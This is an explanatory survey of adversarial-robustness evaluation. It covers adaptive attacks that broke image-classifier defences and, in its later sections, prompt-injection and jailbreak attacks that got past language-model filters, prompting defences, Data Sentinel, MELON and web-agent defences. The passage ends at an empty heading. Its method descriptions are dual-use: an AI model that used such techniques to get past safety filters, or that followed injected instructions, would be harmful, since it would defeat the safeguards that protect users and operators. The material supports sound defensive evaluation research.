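A defence from 2024 had better evidence behind it than most. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, took inspiration from the small, constant movements of the human eye. Their network receives several copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 pixels across down to 4, all with random noise, shifts and changes of colour. They had also noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the network's middle layers still mostly register a dog. So they attached a small classifier to each of many layers and combined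 the results with a rule they call CrossMax:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score, so that no layer can dominate by being overconfident.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer gives to that class.
3. For each class, keep only the score that ranks $k$-th among the layers (third, in the released code), and choose the class with the highest result.

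Without adversarial training, the defence scored about 72% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and about 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also showed that following the gradient from a blank image towards a class produced an image that looked like an object of that class. This seemed to rule out masking, because a gradient that can produce a recognisable object evidently contains information an attack can use.

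It did not rule it out. When Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the loss around a picture, they found a surface covered in spikes. Most of these disappeared when they froze the random changes. CrossMax was also hiding the gradient. Their solution was to build a copy of the network that takes a plain average of the layers, attack the copy, and try the resulting pictures on the real defence. They added one technique at a time:

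| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more samples and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

All of these techniques were at least four years old. The figures come from 100 test pictures, so each could be off by several points, but the overall drop is far too large to be due to chance. The larger models behind the highest claims were not public, so Zhang and colleagues trained their own networks with the published code and did not test the 72% figure directly.

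The original version of the rebuttal reported accuracy close to zero, but its attack was faulty. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. The total change could therefore reach 160 steps out of 255, when the limit was 8. The attackers acknowledged the mistake, and the table shows their corrected results.

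Fort still disputes how weak the defence is. With a stronger model and a correctly limited attack, he measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100, although 20% would still be less than half of the 48% in the original paper. He also argues that some successful attacks change what a picture shows. When he showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures and a short list of labels, most people chose the same wrong label as the network. Two pictures are limited evidence, but his argument is reasonable for images this small and blurry.

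### Cleaning pictures with newer models

Recent defences often clean pictures with a learned model, and some of these mask gradients too. *Keep It Real* (2025) covers several that compress and rebuild the picture before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, left accuracy at 78.84% under an ordinary white-box attack, as high as with no attack. A black-box attack lowered it to 48.76%. BPDA lowered it to 10.94% with the compressor's slope treated as 1, and to 0.98% with a neural network standing in for the compressor.

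In this case the researchers studying the defences ran the stronger attacks themselves, and not every defence failed. Two compressors that rebuild more realistic pictures lost only a little accuracy under these attacks. For one of them, attacks using the true gradient usually worked about as well as attacks using any substitute, which is good evidence that its resistance does not come only from hiding the gradient.

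A failed BPDA attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the researcher may have applied the method wrongly, as happened with SABRE, or the substitute may poorly match the real step. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares simple filters, such as blurring and JPEG compression, with diffusion purifiers, which use an image-generating model to remove the attacker's changes. Simple filters barely change a clean picture, so a slope of 1 is a good approximation. Diffusion purifiers noticeably alter even clean pictures, and BPDA with a slope of 1 works much less well on them.

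Attackers can compute the real gradient through a diffusion purifier, but the computation is easy to get wrong. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) reports that a finer approximation of this gradient lowered the accuracy of DiffPure, a well-known purifier, in all three comparisons. The largest drop was from 46.88% to 28.13%.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, still treats gradient masking as unsolved, with no single procedure that covers every kind of system. It cites Li and colleagues, who found that certain training settings in TRADES, a form of adversarial training, led to masking and made models look more robust than they were. Developers who use adversarial training therefore still have to check for masking.

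## How an attack is fitted to one defence

BPDA and EOT repair the gradient when a defence hides it. The attacker still has to choose which quantity to follow the gradient of, and a good choice for one defence may be useless against the next. Tramèr and colleagues documented how they made that choice for each of their thirteen targets, including the attempts that failed. Their method comes down to five steps:

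1. Read the paper and the code, looking for reasons why the original attack might have failed.
2. Find the part that the defence depends on most.
3. Write a loss that is low only when the attack has succeeded against the whole defence.
4. Minimise that loss with the simplest method that might work, usually projected gradient descent.
5. If the attack fails, find out why, change the loss or the method, and try again.

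The loss here measures how far the attacker still is from the goal, so the attacker tries to lower it.

The second step can save a lot of work. One target combined three networks and added up four terms to score each class. Only one term varied much between classes, and an attack on that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5%.

Researchers can get the third step wrong even in a careful test. One defence had a separate detector for each class, trained to accept real pictures of that class and reject attacked pictures of the others. An ordinary classifier picked a class, and only that class's detector decided whether to accept the picture. The designers' own attack first made the classifier pick a wrong class, then raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. If the classifier labels a cat "truck" while the ship detector has the highest score, the attack keeps improving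 its loss by raising the ship detector's score, but the truck detector still rejects the picture.

Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class in advance, pushed the classifier towards it, and raised only that class's detector score. They repeated this for all nine wrong classes and kept the best result. Accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of clean pictures. The team had initially expected this defence to hold. The designers' loss was not what Tramèr and colleagues call consistent, because a better value did not always mean a stronger attack.

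### Fooling a classifier and a detector together

Carlini and Wagner found a neat way to write a consistent loss for a classifier with a detector attached. They treated the detector's alarm as one more class. Suppose the classifier has $N$ classes with logits $Z_F(x)_i$, and the detector gives a score $Z_D(x)$ that is positive for suspicious pictures. The combined system has $N+1$ scores:

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

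As long as the highest logit is positive, the alarm class wins exactly when the detector's score is above zero. The attacker then picks a target class $t$ and minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} G(x')_i - G(x')_t,\; 0\Big)$$

The left-hand term keeps the change small, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The right-hand term reaches zero only when the target class scores at least as high as every other class, including the alarm.

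Suppose an attacker wants a handwritten 3 to pass as an 8. With made-up scores, the right-hand term (leaving out $c$) might develop like this:

| Picture | Logit for "3" | Logit for "8" | Detector score | Alarm class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10 | 6 | −0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Classifier fooled, detector not | 7 | 12 | 0.5 | 18 | 6 |
| Both fooled | 7 | 12 | −0.2 | 9.6 | 0 |

In the second row the classifier already outputs "8", but the loss is higher than for the unaltered picture because the detector would flag the altered one. An attacker who follows this loss has no reason to stop there.

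Multiplying by the highest logit keeps the alarm score on the same scale as the other scores. If one part of the loss were thousands of times larger than another, no value of $c$ would balance them.

### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors in 2017, using this combined loss or a variation on it where they needed one. They measured the length of each change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. When there was no defence, the attack needed changes with an average length of 2.05 on handwritten digits. Several of the detectors used principal component analysis, which breaks pictures into patterns and ranks the patterns by how much they vary across a dataset.

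| What the detector relies on | Result |
|---|---|
| An extra "attacked" class in the classifier | Every attack succeeded; length on digits rose to 2.26 |
| A separate network trained on attacked pictures | Every attack succeeded; length on digits rose to 2.31 |
| A separate network connected to the classifier's inner layers | Length on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.169 to 0.227, still invisible |
| Unusual use of the lowest-ranked patterns | Worked on digits because their borders are blank; an attack could leave those patterns alone |
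| Classifying from the top-ranked patterns only | Less robust than a standard image network with no defence |
| Patterns in the inner layers | First stage caught 62% of ordinary attacks on digits and flagged 37% of clean pictures |
| A statistical comparison of whole sets of pictures | Missed a set of 100 attacked digits and a set of 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures |
| Similarity to training pictures in the last inner layer | Length on digits rose to 3.81, where people begin to notice; useless on CIFAR-10 |
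| Steady answers when parts of the network are switched off at random | 98% of attacks succeeded; length on digits rose to 3.68 |
| Blurring the picture first | No increase in length |

Some of these detectors had seemed to work very well against weak attacks. The one connected to the inner layers caught 99% of pictures made with two simple methods. Against a stronger attack that ignored the detector, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with false alarms on 28% of clean pictures. They found this detector very hard to train, and they had to rebuild seven of the ten defences because the original code was not available. Poor reconstruction could explain part of this detector's result, but it can hardly explain the results for all ten defences.

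Defeating the detector that switches off parts of the network took two attempts. This detector runs the network 30 times and flags a picture if the answers vary too much. The first attack used a combined loss like the one above, and the detector still caught 60% of the pictures. According to Carlini and Wagner, the attack failed because the detector measured variation in the probabilities, which can differ by orders of magnitude, so no value of $c$ worked.

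Carlini and Wagner stopped trying to lower the variation directly. They fixed several random versions of the network and added up their ordinary classification losses. If every version gives the target class, the answers barely vary and the detector does not flag the input. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times larger than without the defence, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken.

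### Two defences that needed opposite attacks

Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences. When the designers ran their own adaptive tests on these defences, they often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for the new one. The attacks that succeeded used only known techniques, but they differed greatly from each other.

One target, *The Odds are Odd*, was a detector based on random noise. Its designers expected noise to change a network's logits much more on an attacked picture than on a clean one. If $y$ is the predicted class, $i$ another class, $z$ the logits and $\delta$ the noise, the detector computes

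$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big] + \big[z(x)_y - z(x)_i\big]$$

and rejects the picture if the total is too high for any $i$. The right-hand bracket is the lead of the predicted class before the noise. The left-hand one is the average lead of the other class after it, which is negative if the prediction survives.

On a clean picture, the predicted class might lead by 6 before the noise and 5 after it, a drop of 1. Projected gradient descent pushes for as much confidence as possible, so the lead might fall from 30 to 12, a drop of 18. An attack that makes the smallest possible change leaves the lead close to zero before the noise, and afterwards the original class might be ahead by 8, a drop of about 8. The detector catches both attacks. Averaging over the noise with EOT makes the wrong answer more stable but leaves the excessive confidence in place, and the designers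 found that this attack rarely succeeded.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the attacked picture needed ordinary confidence and ordinary stability. They took a clean picture $x_t$ from another class and searched for a small change that reproduced its logits:

$$\min_{x'} \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The paper's claimed detection rate was 71.4%. Against this attack, the detector caught 17%, and a version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise and needed more computation caught 10%. Applying EOT to the new loss reduced the detection rate to zero, below the detector's false-alarm rate on clean pictures.

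Another target, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. It has no detector. A tiny change to the picture can change which values are kept, which makes the output jump. The designers intended these jumps to make the gradient useless to an attacker.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran projected gradient descent for 400 steps, up from 40 in the original test. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to succeed by chance. They then plotted the loss close to a clean picture and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within changes of 0.1%. The gradient at one point describes only the stretch around that point, so at each step they averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture to find the overall slope. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to zero on the plain network, and from 50% to 0.16% on one that also used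 adversarial training.

Copying another picture's logits would not have solved this problem, because that loss would jump in the same places. Averaging had already failed against the noise detector, where the loss itself was wrong. The other eleven targets needed further variations:

| Idea behind the defence | Original result | New result | What the new attack did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative classifier with a detector | Accuracy above zero even with very large changes | 0% on CIFAR-10 | Copied another picture's internal features |
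| Compressing the picture | Over 75% accuracy with 55 pixels changed | Typical attack changed 14.8 pixels | Included the compression in the gradient |
| A new training loss | 24% accuracy | Under 0.5% | Aimed directly at each class's reference point |
| Networks combined with error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Removed steps that made the gradient unstable |
| Networks trained to disagree | 48% | 0% | Took more and larger steps, then switched method |
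| Networks with different numerical precision | 13.5% at a budget of 0.1 | 1.5% at a budget of 0.031 | Averaged the networks' probabilities |
| Comparing part of a speech transcript with the whole | Some attacks failed even with unlimited changes | Every attack succeeded | Attacked the whole recording and several parts together |
| Mixing the input with other pictures | About 57% | 43.9% | Included the mixing in the gradient |
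| Deleting pixels and reconstructing them | 50% | 32% | Averaged over the random deletions |
| One detector per class | 30% | 11% | Fixed the target class in advance |
| Testing stability and distance from a mistake | 8.5% or 32% attack success, depending on the loss | 0% accuracy, nothing detected | Searched between the clean picture and a confident mistake |

From this variety, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They also argued informally that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. The thirteen cases support the first conclusion well, but the second is less well supported because the informal argument concerns an attack fixed in advance. It does not rule out a program, such as an AI agent, that designs a new attack for each defence.

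### Combining attacks

Testers usually run several attacks, and how they combine the results can greatly change the accuracy they report. Suppose they have ten pictures, all classified correctly before the attacks. Attack A fools the network on pictures 1 to 4, attack B on 4 to 7, and attack C on 7 to 10. Each attack leaves six pictures correct, so a table with one row per attack shows 60% accuracy three times. But at least one attack works on each picture, so an attacker who tries all three on every picture reduces accuracy to 0%.

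If $c(a,x)$ is 1 when the network still gets picture $x$ right under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise, the two calculations for $n$ pictures are

$$\min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x c(a,x) = 60\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_a c(a,x) = 0\%$$

Only the right-hand one follows the advice of Carlini and colleagues on combining attacks.

AutoAttack does this automatically with four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One uses the usual loss, and the other uses the loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits. The third attack searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random changes instead of using gradients. The tester does not have to tune any of them.

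In practice the four attacks overlap much more than A, B and C. In the main results of *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combining them lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points compared with the best single attack on the same model. The larger benefit of combining them is that the evaluation doesn't depend on any one attack working. Square Attack did up to 70 points worse than the best attack on some models, and a tester cannot know beforehand which attack will fail.

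In 2020, AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, reduced accuracy below the originally reported figure for 48 of 49 models without randomness. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. On the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 points of that from an attack requiring much more computation. Running a standard suite can therefore largely settle whether the original researchers used a weak or badly tuned attack. It also lets people compare models on equal terms. AutoAttack's creators proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

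AutoAttack adjusts its steps to the model but not its losses, so it cannot be applied directly to most detectors. It can also fall short on plain classifiers. It left a k-Winners network with adversarial training at 18.5% accuracy, whereas a hand-designed attack reduced a network of the same type to 0.16%. Tramèr and colleagues note that AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied and only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates the choice of attacks in the suite, but it builds its combinations from AutoAttack's four attacks.

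### Checks that expose a weak test

A reader can often tell that a test was too weak without designing a better attack. Carlini and colleagues published a checklist in 2019, based on faults they had seen in real papers. The most useful checks compare results that should stand in a known order:

- More steps must not help the defender. Once an attack has run long enough, doubling the steps should change almost nothing.
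- An attack with many steps must beat one with a single step.
- A larger budget must make the attack more successful, and unlimited changes must bring accuracy down to the level of guessing or below.
- White-box attacks must beat black-box attacks, transfer attacks and random noise. This should hold for nearly every individual picture as well as on average.
- An attack designed for the defence must beat one that ignores it.
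- The attack must succeed on a similar model with the defence removed.

The networks trained to disagree failed the check on steps, because their designers had tested them with an attack of only ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy under attack fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250, after which more steps made no difference. Repeating the attack from new starting points lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture and works back towards the original, eventually reduced accuracy to zero.

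The defence with error-correcting codes failed the check on unlimited changes. At a budget of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every picture grey, so accuracy should be no better than guessing among ten classes, but the paper reported almost 40%. The designers plotted accuracy against budget and took its quick fall as evidence that their gradients were sound, but they overlooked that accuracy never fell to the level of guessing.

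Square Attack, a black-box attack, reduced the k-Winners network's accuracy to 20.4%, while the best of AutoAttack's gradient attacks reduced it only to 32.3%. This suggests that the network's gradient is misleading. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, has a warning flag for this pattern.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically, because a worthless defence could pass every check and some of the strongest defences known at the time did not pass them all.

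### Automatic warnings

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned part of this diagnosis into software. Their program monitors an attack as it runs and looks for six faults:

| Fault | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing | It is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| The gradient is too noisy | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 points very close by | EOT |
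| The attack succeeds but returns a later, failed picture | A success appears along the way but not at the end | Keep the best picture found |
| The attack stops too early | The last ten steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement | More steps, or larger ones |
| The attack targets a simplified copy of the defence | The picture fools the copy but not the real system | Include the whole defence in the loss |
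| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with unlimited changes | Change the loss |

The third fault is an ordinary programming mistake that Pintor and colleagues found in the four most popular Python libraries for making adversarial examples. A tester using one of these libraries could break a defence without knowing it.

The program was tried on seven defences with weak tests. Accuracy was between 32% and 95% under the original tests and between 0% and 9% under the repaired ones. Most of these defences were chosen because others had already broken them, so the experiment shows that the warnings would have caught known mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch new ones. The program gave no warnings for two sound tests, which suggests that it does not flag every test.

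The program also flagged two of AutoAttack's component attacks on six further models, all from leading conferences. Even when allowed to change the pictures without limit, the attacks failed on at least two of the ten checked for each model. Pintor and colleagues call those evaluations unreliable. But they did not find lower accuracy, so the warnings justify attacking these models again but do not show that the defences are broken.

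A program can apply the first four repairs with little help. The last two require someone to write a new loss for the particular defence, which Pintor and colleagues say is hard to automate. A defence is not proved robust when the program reports no faults, because the program checks only for faults that researchers already know about.

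## Defences for language models

Testers of image defences can rely on an agreed limit on how much an attacker may change an image, and on a gradient that leads towards the worst change within that limit. Testers of language model defences have neither in a usable form. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem has become harder to define, solve and measure. Researchers have worked for a decade on small changes to images without solving even that problem, and Rando and his co-authors warn that another decade of work on language models may bring little progress.

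### Why text is harder to test

The limit on how much an attacker may change a picture excludes trivial successes, such as replacing a cat with a dog, where the classifier should change its answer. A language model that should never give instructions for a weapon has to refuse however the request is worded, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. That leaves them without a clear rule for excluding trivial successes. For example, a user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gets harmful output but learns nothing new.

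It is also harder to tell when an attack has succeeded. A tester can compare a classifier's answer with the correct label, but even people struggle to judge whether instructions for a bomb would work. Most researchers therefore use another language model as the judge, and its mistakes can make a defence look weaker or stronger than it is. Some judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. An attack may also fool the judge along with the target, so a real success goes unrecorded. And if a defence contains a filter similar to the judge, it will score almost perfectly, because it blocks the answers that the judge would have counted as successful attacks.

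Programs that search for attacks can also exploit a flawed score. Nasr and colleagues found that one of their programs raised its score against a defence by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence, so they checked their attacks by hand.

Searching for an adversarial prompt is slow because text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can't change a token slightly as they can the brightness of a pixel. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used automated attack, uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, tries them out and keeps the best. According to Nasr and his co-authors, GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of 20 tokens. Even then, it usually optimises a stand-in for the attacker's real goal, such as the probability that the model's answer opens with agreement.

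Simple programs found more damaging inputs for image models than any person could, but Rando and colleagues report that people are still better than programs at attacking language models. Results on commercial models are also hard to reproduce, because developers update the models without notice and often patch an attack soon after someone reports it.

Some researchers are more optimistic. They argue that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than misclassification, since a model only has to avoid certain behaviour on every input, whereas a classifier has to classify every input correctly. Others think that a system with several safeguards could be secure enough without being perfect. Either may be true, but showing it for a particular system still requires measuring how often that system fails under a strong attack.

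### Replaying old attacks

Without a strong attack that takes little compute, many researchers resorted to static evaluation. They take a published list of jailbreaks or injections that worked on earlier models, run it against the new defence and report the share that succeeds. Nasr and colleagues cite eight examples, including the model card for xAI's Grok 4. Other researchers run an optimiser such as GCG, but with a small compute budget and without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider these evaluations worse than those used in image research ten years earlier.

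A third method falls in between. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a first round of tests in which Google's researchers optimised attacks against Gemini 2.0 without a defence, then replayed them with each defence switched on. These attacks are tailored to the model, so they are stronger than an old list of attacks, but they are not optimised to get around the defence.

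A static test can even give a perfect score to a model that has no added defence. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an AI agent does office and travel tasks while someone plants instructions in the material it reads. Its standard fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Nasr and his co-authors searched for a new attack in each case and succeeded in 75% of them. A researcher who added a worthless defence to GPT-5 Mini and ran only the fixed attack would have seen it succeed 0% of the time and might have credited the defence.

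### Twelve defences in four families

Nasr and his co-authors attacked twelve defences with the same basic loop:

1. Propose some candidate inputs.
2. Run them against the defended system and score the results.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Use what they reveal to propose better ones, and repeat.

They ran this loop in four ways. The first was GCG, which they used on a single defence. In the second, a language model proposed an input, received the system's response and a score, and tried again, five times per session. After 32 sessions on each case, reinforcement learning adjusted the model's weights so that it would propose better inputs. The third was an evolutionary search, in which one language model rewrote earlier candidates and another rated the results from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries per case. The fourth used human participants in a public competition with $20,000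 in prizes.

Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The table gives the original figure where Nasr and colleagues state it. For defences marked with an asterisk, it gives the team's own results on AgentDojo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. Without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded against that model in 30% of cases and the search in 100%.

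| Defence | How it works | Original or static result | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompting** | | | |
| Spotlighting* | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching* | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against known jailbreaks | – | 98% |
| **Training on known attacks** | | | |
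| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injected instructions | – | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | The same, tested on agents | 2% | 96% |
| **Filters** | | | |
| Protect AI* | Classifies incoming text as safe or unsafe | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard* | The same | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard* | The same | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor* | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% |
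| **Secret knowledge** | | | |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Near zero | Every case tested |
| MELON, on Llama 3.3 70B | Checks whether the agent takes the same actions without the user's request | 23% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Several defences did little even against the fixed attack. Spotlighting and Model Armor each lowered its success rate on Gemini from 30% to 28%. Nasr and his co-authors also mention a success rate as low as 1% for the fixed attack against prompting defences, but they measured it on Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. The fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time on that model before they added Spotlighting. Readers therefore need to know the same model's success rate without a defence to judge how much the defence helped.

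The prompting defences fail because they only make the user's task more prominent, so an injected instruction can still work if it appears to serve that task. Nasr and his co-authors conclude that these defences add no robustness, although Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. That drop may be partly due to chance, because they ran the search once per case and say that results varied a lot between runs.

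Training language models on known attacks repeats an error from image research, where a network trained on a fixed set of attacks soon failed against new ones. Image networks became meaningfully robust only when they were trained on freshly generated attacks.

Apart from Model Armor, whose design Google has not published, the filters are small language models that their developers trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks. During the search, the attacker received the filter's confidence score as well as its decision, and could use the score to tell whether a rejected input had come close to passing. Many of the successful inputs look harmless out of context, so a filter strict enough to block them would also block a lot of ordinary text. PIGuard held up best, but with it in place the Gemini agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. A less strict version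 might be more useful but easier to evade. Nasr and his co-authors found that combining several filters did not solve the problem, though they think filters are still worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

Data Sentinel gives a model a secret key to repeat and tells it to ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it is probably following instructions in the text, and the system raises an alarm. The attack was guided by a score that covered both of its goals, getting the model to repeat the key and changing the model's task. Under attack, the system did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

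MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same actions again, the material must have caused them. This works only if an injected instruction has the same effect in both runs. The search reached a 76% success rate without any knowledge of the defence, because it happened to find inputs that took effect only in the first run. With access to the paper and code, the attacker could look for such inputs on purpose, and the rate rose to 95%. MELON's designers can easily replace the hidden request if it leaks, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, but the defence would still assume that the agent responds to an injected instruction the same way in both runs.

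### What the attacks cost

Nasr and his co-authors assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, and they leave open how hard that would be for a typical criminal. In the AgentDojo tests, however, the successful searches were short. The median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defence and the model. On Gemini it was 13 with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out failed searches, so they understate the effort required, but a few dozen queries is still a small number.

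The researchers also warn against using their figures to rank the defences. They wanted to show that existing tests mislead. They followed each paper's own test where they could, so the tasks and the definition of success vary, and they chose the attack they expected to work best on each defence. The twelve defences also don't represent every kind. The researchers left out systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on those were bound to fail in most of the chosen cases.

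More than 500 people took part in the competition. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants together in 100%. The search was run only once, whereas up to several hundred people attempted each combination, and one person's success counted for the whole group. Three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Skilled people were therefore still slightly ahead of this program, but by much less than the difference between 69% and 100% suggests.

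The competition also shows that the share of attempts that succeed can be a poor measure of a defence. Participants attacked five defences, each on six models, and also attacked the same models without the defence. In 17 of the 30 pairs, a larger share of attempts succeeded with the defence than without it. On one version of Gemini, for example, the rate was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. This is probably because different people took on different challenges, and some submitted far more attempts than others, rather than because the defences helped the attackers. MELON produced one of the few large drops, from 11.1% to 0.4% on another version of Gemini, so it may have made successful attacks rarer without preventing them.

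### Adapting the attack, or just using a stronger one

Seven months earlier, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had reported attacks that succeeded more than half the time against each of eight prompt injection defences. The attacks targeted two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and assumed full access to the models' internals. The defences included two detectors, a rewording step, a warning in the prompt, and training on injected instructions. That training had reduced the success rate of plain attacks on Vicuna from 56% to 12%.

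To get past a detector, Zhan and her co-authors combined two goals in a single loss: steering the agent and escaping detection. Carlini had done much the same against the honeypot detector for images. When the agent and the detector split text into tokens differently, Zhan and her co-authors alternated between the two goals at each step. A detector that had caught 61% of plain attacks caught 1% of the new attacks on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

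Comparing plain attacks with adaptive ones exaggerates the importance of adapting. Plain attacks succeeded against Llama only 9% of the time even without a defence, so part of the later increase comes simply from using an optimiser. For two defences, Zhan and colleagues separated the two effects by also testing strings that they had optimised without the defence in place:

| Defence | Model | Optimised without the defence | Optimised against the defence |
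|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting text that looks like gibberish | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Rewording the incoming text | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Both attacks in each row use an optimiser, and the one adapted to the defence does far better, except against rewording on Vicuna, where that defence was already weak. The gibberish filter caught 65% of strings from ordinary GCG, but only about 1% after Zhan and her co-authors switched to a method that builds readable text token by token.

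The evidence is limited because the experiments used only 100 test cases, tested each defence separately and did not measure how much the defences interfere with normal use. Someone attacking a commercial service would also not normally have access to the model's gradients, though most of the attacks by Nasr and his co-authors did not need them.

### Agents that browse the web

By late 2026 researchers were asking the same question about agents that operate websites. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built mock web pages with a pop-up leading to a harmful download, a fake sign-in page or a request for permissions. One type of agent saw only a screenshot, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and links. The attacker could revise the pop-up as many as ten times, using the defence's responses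 as feedback. An attack counted as successful if the agent completed the harmful step before any alarm was raised.

Across all defences, the average success rate was about 92% for both types of agent. But most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages, before any adaptation:

| Defence | Screenshot agent: fixed pages | Adapted pages | Agent with page elements: fixed pages | Adapted pages |
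|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | – | 89.3% | – |
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| In-Context Defense | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| All others | 91.5–98.7% | 95.9–99.3% | 87.0–93.7% | 92.0–97.4% |

In an older benchmark, the pop-ups openly state what the attacker wants, and several of these defences reduce the attacks' success rate to almost zero. The new pop-ups look like ordinary notices, and the harmful destination does not appear on the screen. Switching to this different kind of fixed attack was enough to reveal weaknesses in most of the defences. Testing against a fixed list of attacks can mislead because the attacks are not adapted to the defence and because they all resemble each other.

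SnapGuard did well on the fixed pages largely by accident. It raises an alarm when a screenshot looks too simple, and the plain borders in the test screenshots were enough to trigger it. DeAction also did well on these pages, but with the agent that receives page elements, it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their attack pages. The success rate fell from 91.5% to zero for the screenshot agent and from 87.0% to zero for the other, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% and 76.7% respectively. The starting rates match those for the fixed pages, so the zeros show only that the detector learned to recognise those pages, not that it could resist a new search. The main experiments used one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as both agent and attacker. The attacks also worked on two other models, with average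 success rates between 84% and 95%, but larger commercial agents may be less susceptible.

### One success in two hundred attempts

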